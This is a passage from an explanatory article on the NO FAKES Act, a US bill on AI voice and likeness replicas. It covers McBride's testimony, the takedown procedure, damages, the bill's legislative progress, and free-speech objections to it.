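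These worries are mostly about deception, but the bill also covers replicas that deceive no one. If a fan posted a new song in McBride's cloned voice and clearly labelled it as AI, she could still have it removed, and could sue if the fan knowingly left it up, because a disclaimer is no defence under the bill. She wouldn't have to show that the song had harmed her. In her written statement, McBride spoke of removing a "harmful deepfake", but she also argued that people should have the power to say yes or no to any use of "their most personal human attributes". That argument from consent is reasonable, but a rule based on it is harder to defend against free-speech objections than a rule against deceiving people.

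Klobuchar used the actor Jamie Lee Curtis's experience to show why victims need a way to get deepfakes removed without going to court. Curtis had publicly asked Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to take down an advertisement in which a deepfake of her endorsed a dental product. Meta removed it after she contacted the company directly. "Most people don't have that kind of influence," Klobuchar said.

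### The fan who sold a house

McBride told the senators about one real victim, a fan who "believed they were talking to me" and sold a house and sent the money to an impostor. In Lima-Strong's transcript, she doesn't say that the impostor used AI, and criminals have long posed as celebrities using only typed messages and stolen photographs. This kind of fraud was already a crime, whatever method the impostor used.

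The NO FAKES Act would probably have added little. If the impostor only typed, there was no copied voice or face for the bill to cover. The bill deals with replicas that someone makes available to the public, so it probably wouldn't cover a voice clone used in private phone calls either. If a fake video had appeared on a social network, McBride could have had it removed, perhaps before the fan saw it, and could have subpoenaed the network to identify whoever posted it. But only she or a record company could have sued under the bill, so the fan would still have needed fraud law to get the money back.

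She had told a more fitting story a moment earlier, though about a much smaller loss. She had bought a collagen supplement on Instagram because the singer LeAnn Rimes and others appeared to recommend it, and she realized as she testified that she didn't know whether it was really them. The advertisement was public, so if it was fake, Rimes could have used the bill to get it removed, which would have protected customers too.

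### A right over copies of a voice

Donaldson (2026), writing for the law firm Holland & Knight, describes the bill as creating a new federal intellectual property right for every individual. It would sit beside several older protections:

| Law | What it stops | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright in a recording | Copying that recording | The owner, often a record company |
| Fraud law | Deceiving someone to get their money | The person cheated; the state can also prosecute |
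| Right of publicity | Commercial use of a name, voice or likeness, under rules that vary by state | The person imitated, and in some states the heirs |
| NO FAKES Act | Publishing a realistic computer-generated copy of a voice or likeness without permission | The person copied, the heirs or, for a singer, a record company with an exclusive contract |

The bill overlaps most with the right of publicity. In 1988 a federal appeals court allowed Bette Midler to sue under California law over a car advertisement in which one of her former backing singers imitated her. The NO FAKES Act wouldn't have helped Midler, because it covers only computer-generated copies. But it would apply in every state, and to copies that aren't used to sell anything. State laws that already dealt with digital replicas on 2 January 2025, including Tennessee's ELVIS Act, would stay in force, so YouTube wouldn't quite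 get the single national framework it wanted.

McBride's own catalogue includes a hard case, a 2008 duet of "Blue Christmas" with Elvis Presley, made for an album that added new singers to his old recordings. Presley had been dead for 31 years and could not agree or refuse. The duet would still be lawful under the NO FAKES Act, because the definition of a digital replica excludes samples and remixes that the recording's copyright holder has authorised. The exemption makes sense because Presley really sang those words, and the producers changed only what listeners hear around them. If they had used AI to make him sing something he never recorded, they would have needed permission from whoever controls the rights to his voice.

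But the duet doesn't quite fit McBride's principle that each person should say yes or no. A genuine recording needs only the copyright holder's permission, even if the new setting changes what the performance means. The bill also wouldn't have stopped Sean Hannity from playing only the chorus of "Independence Day."

The bill partly addresses her fear of posthumous fakes. A singer's heirs would inherit the right for ten years and could renew it every five years, up to 70 years after the death, if they showed that the voice was still in authorised public use. Keeping an identifiable recording on sale would count. McBride's heirs could therefore control her voice for decades by leaving her albums on streaming services and filing the renewals, but they could also authorise a clone that she would have hated.

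During her lifetime, she could not sell the right outright, the way she sold much of her royalty income to Primary Wave. She could license it for up to ten years at a time, in a signed agreement with a "reasonably specific description" of the intended uses. For performers under 18, the limit would be five years, and a court would have to approve the agreement. These rules would protect the younger singers she worried about from signing away their voices for life. A newcomer with little bargaining power could still sign away the right for ten years, and the company could keep using replicas made in that time if the licence allowed it.

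Senator Hawley questioned YouTube about AI training and objected that singers seemed to consent to it just by clicking to accept the terms of service. Training a model on McBride's recordings would not by itself violate the NO FAKES Act, which covers publishing replicas and offering tools mainly designed or marketed for making unauthorised replicas of particular people. A general music generator that could also imitate McBride would normally fall outside the bill. Singers who object to training have to rely on copyright and their contracts, and McBride didn't ask the senators to change that.

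### How a takedown would work

The bill's notice-and-takedown procedure lets a platform avoid liability by acting promptly on a proper complaint. For a cloned song, it would go like this:

1. The singer or her representative sends the platform a signed notice. It identifies the song and where to find it, and states a good-faith belief that the singer didn't authorise it and that no exception applies.
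2. The platform removes the song "as soon as is technologically and practically feasible" and tells both sides.
3. A site built on users' uploads also removes later uploads that match the song's digital fingerprint, a code unique to that piece of material.
4. The person who posted the song can send a counter-notice explaining, under penalty of perjury, why the removal was a mistake. A notary must witness the signature in person.
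5. The platform may then restore the song after at least 14 days, unless the singer sues.

This gives McBride most of what she asked for, since she could get a fake removed without going to a judge. Glazier particularly valued the fingerprinting, because artists wouldn't have to keep watching a platform and sending the same complaint. But fingerprinting works only against copies of the same material, so McBride would have to send a new notice if someone generated a new song in her voice.

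The bill also sets no deadline in hours, unlike the TAKE IT DOWN Act. At the hearing, Blackburn asked Carlos whether YouTube's existing removals took hours or days, and Carlos didn't have a figure.

If a case reached court, a person who knowingly published an unauthorised replica would owe at least $5,000 per work. A platform that ignored a valid notice would owe at least $25,000 if it had otherwise made a good-faith effort to comply, and as much as $750,000 if it hadn't. The singer could instead claim her actual losses plus the other side's profits, if that total was higher. A court could add punitive damages for malice or fraud. A winning claimant would recover her legal fees, but a winning defendant would do so only if the claimant had sued in bad faith.

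### From committee to the Senate floor

Sixteen senators, eight from each party, introduced S. 4591 on 20 May 2026. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* counts this as the bill's fourth appearance in roughly three years, including the 2023 discussion draft. The Judiciary Committee approved it on 18 June by unanimous voice vote. In IPWatchdog's *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (2026), Glazier welcomed the vote and cited a figure that 92% of consumers worry about the effects of deepfakes, though this doesn't show that they support the bill's remedy.

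The committee also adopted an amendment limiting liability, without objection, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). The text it sent to the full Senate protects people who publish an AI voice that resembles a real person's purely by coincidence, but only if that person isn't publicly known or the voice has no commercial value. McBride could therefore still sue over an accidental resemblance, while an unknown young singer might not be able to. Other changes help singers by preventing creditors from taking a living person's right in a bankruptcy and adding a rule that records on sale would count as public use.

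On 30 September Blackburn tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that skips the vote but fails if one senator objects. Ted Cruz objected, although he had voted for the bill in committee. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which relays Politico's reporting, describes a long feud between the two senators over whether Congress should stop states from regulating AI. That summer Cruz had told President Trump that a larger package including the NO FAKES Act had no realistic chance in the Senate, so his motives may have been partly tactical, though that doesn't make his arguments wrong. Coons called the bill "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is."

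Cruz objected again on 17 November. The bill may still have majority support, but an ordinary vote takes floor time, and little is left before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If both chambers haven't passed the bill by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

### The free-speech objections

Cruz said the bill might apply to satire such as The Onion's, or to AI images and videos like those Trump shares on social media. Blackburn replied that it was no threat to free speech and called it a tool against online scams that would clearly be illegal offline. She had made the same case in May in *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026), saying that AI should not give "scammers and online predators a free pass".

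The bill's text mostly supports her on The Onion. Unless the replica is sexually explicit, the bill exempts satire, parody, commentary, criticism and scholarship, along with news reports in which the replica is relevant, many documentaries, and fleeting uses. But the exception for satire applies only to uses "consistent with the public interest", and courts would have to decide what that means. A realistic video of a politician that viewers might not recognise as a joke may or may not qualify. Blackburn's comparison with scams doesn't resolve this, because the bill also covers replicas that cheat nobody.

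Other critics worry about what platforms would do before any court became involved. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, opposes the bill. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Trendacosta (2026) argues in *Tell Congress* that the bill would add a layer of internet censorship instead of targeting the real privacy harms. At the 2025 hearing, Coons himself asked Carlos about the concern that platforms would remove lawful posts for fear of lawsuits. She pointed to the exceptions for parody, satire and news.

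Her answer was too quick, because a platform that gets a complaint about a parody has to guess how a court would rule. Under the bill, it owes nothing if it removes a lawful parody, but it may owe $25,000 or much more if it wrongly leaves up a replica. The bill reduces liability if the platform reasonably believed the material wasn't a digital replica. That protection doesn't appear to cover a platform that knew the material was a replica but reasonably believed it was parody.

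The bill discourages careless complaints by making anyone who knowingly sends a false notice liable for at least $25,000, and failing to consider the exceptions in good faith counts as knowing. But the person who posted the parody would have to sue to collect. To get the parody restored, that person must find a notary and supply an address and telephone number, which the platform passes to the complainant, and the platform can still refuse to restore it. A complainant can also get a subpoena for the person's identity from a court clerk, without a judge weighing the case. These rules would be a serious burden for an anonymous satirist, but much less of one for a record company with staff lawyers.

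Congress could meet much of this objection by protecting platforms that reasonably believe an exception applies and by dropping the notary requirement. McBride would lose little protection, because a platform could hardly claim to have mistaken a serious song excusing domestic violence, in her voice and under her name, for a parody.
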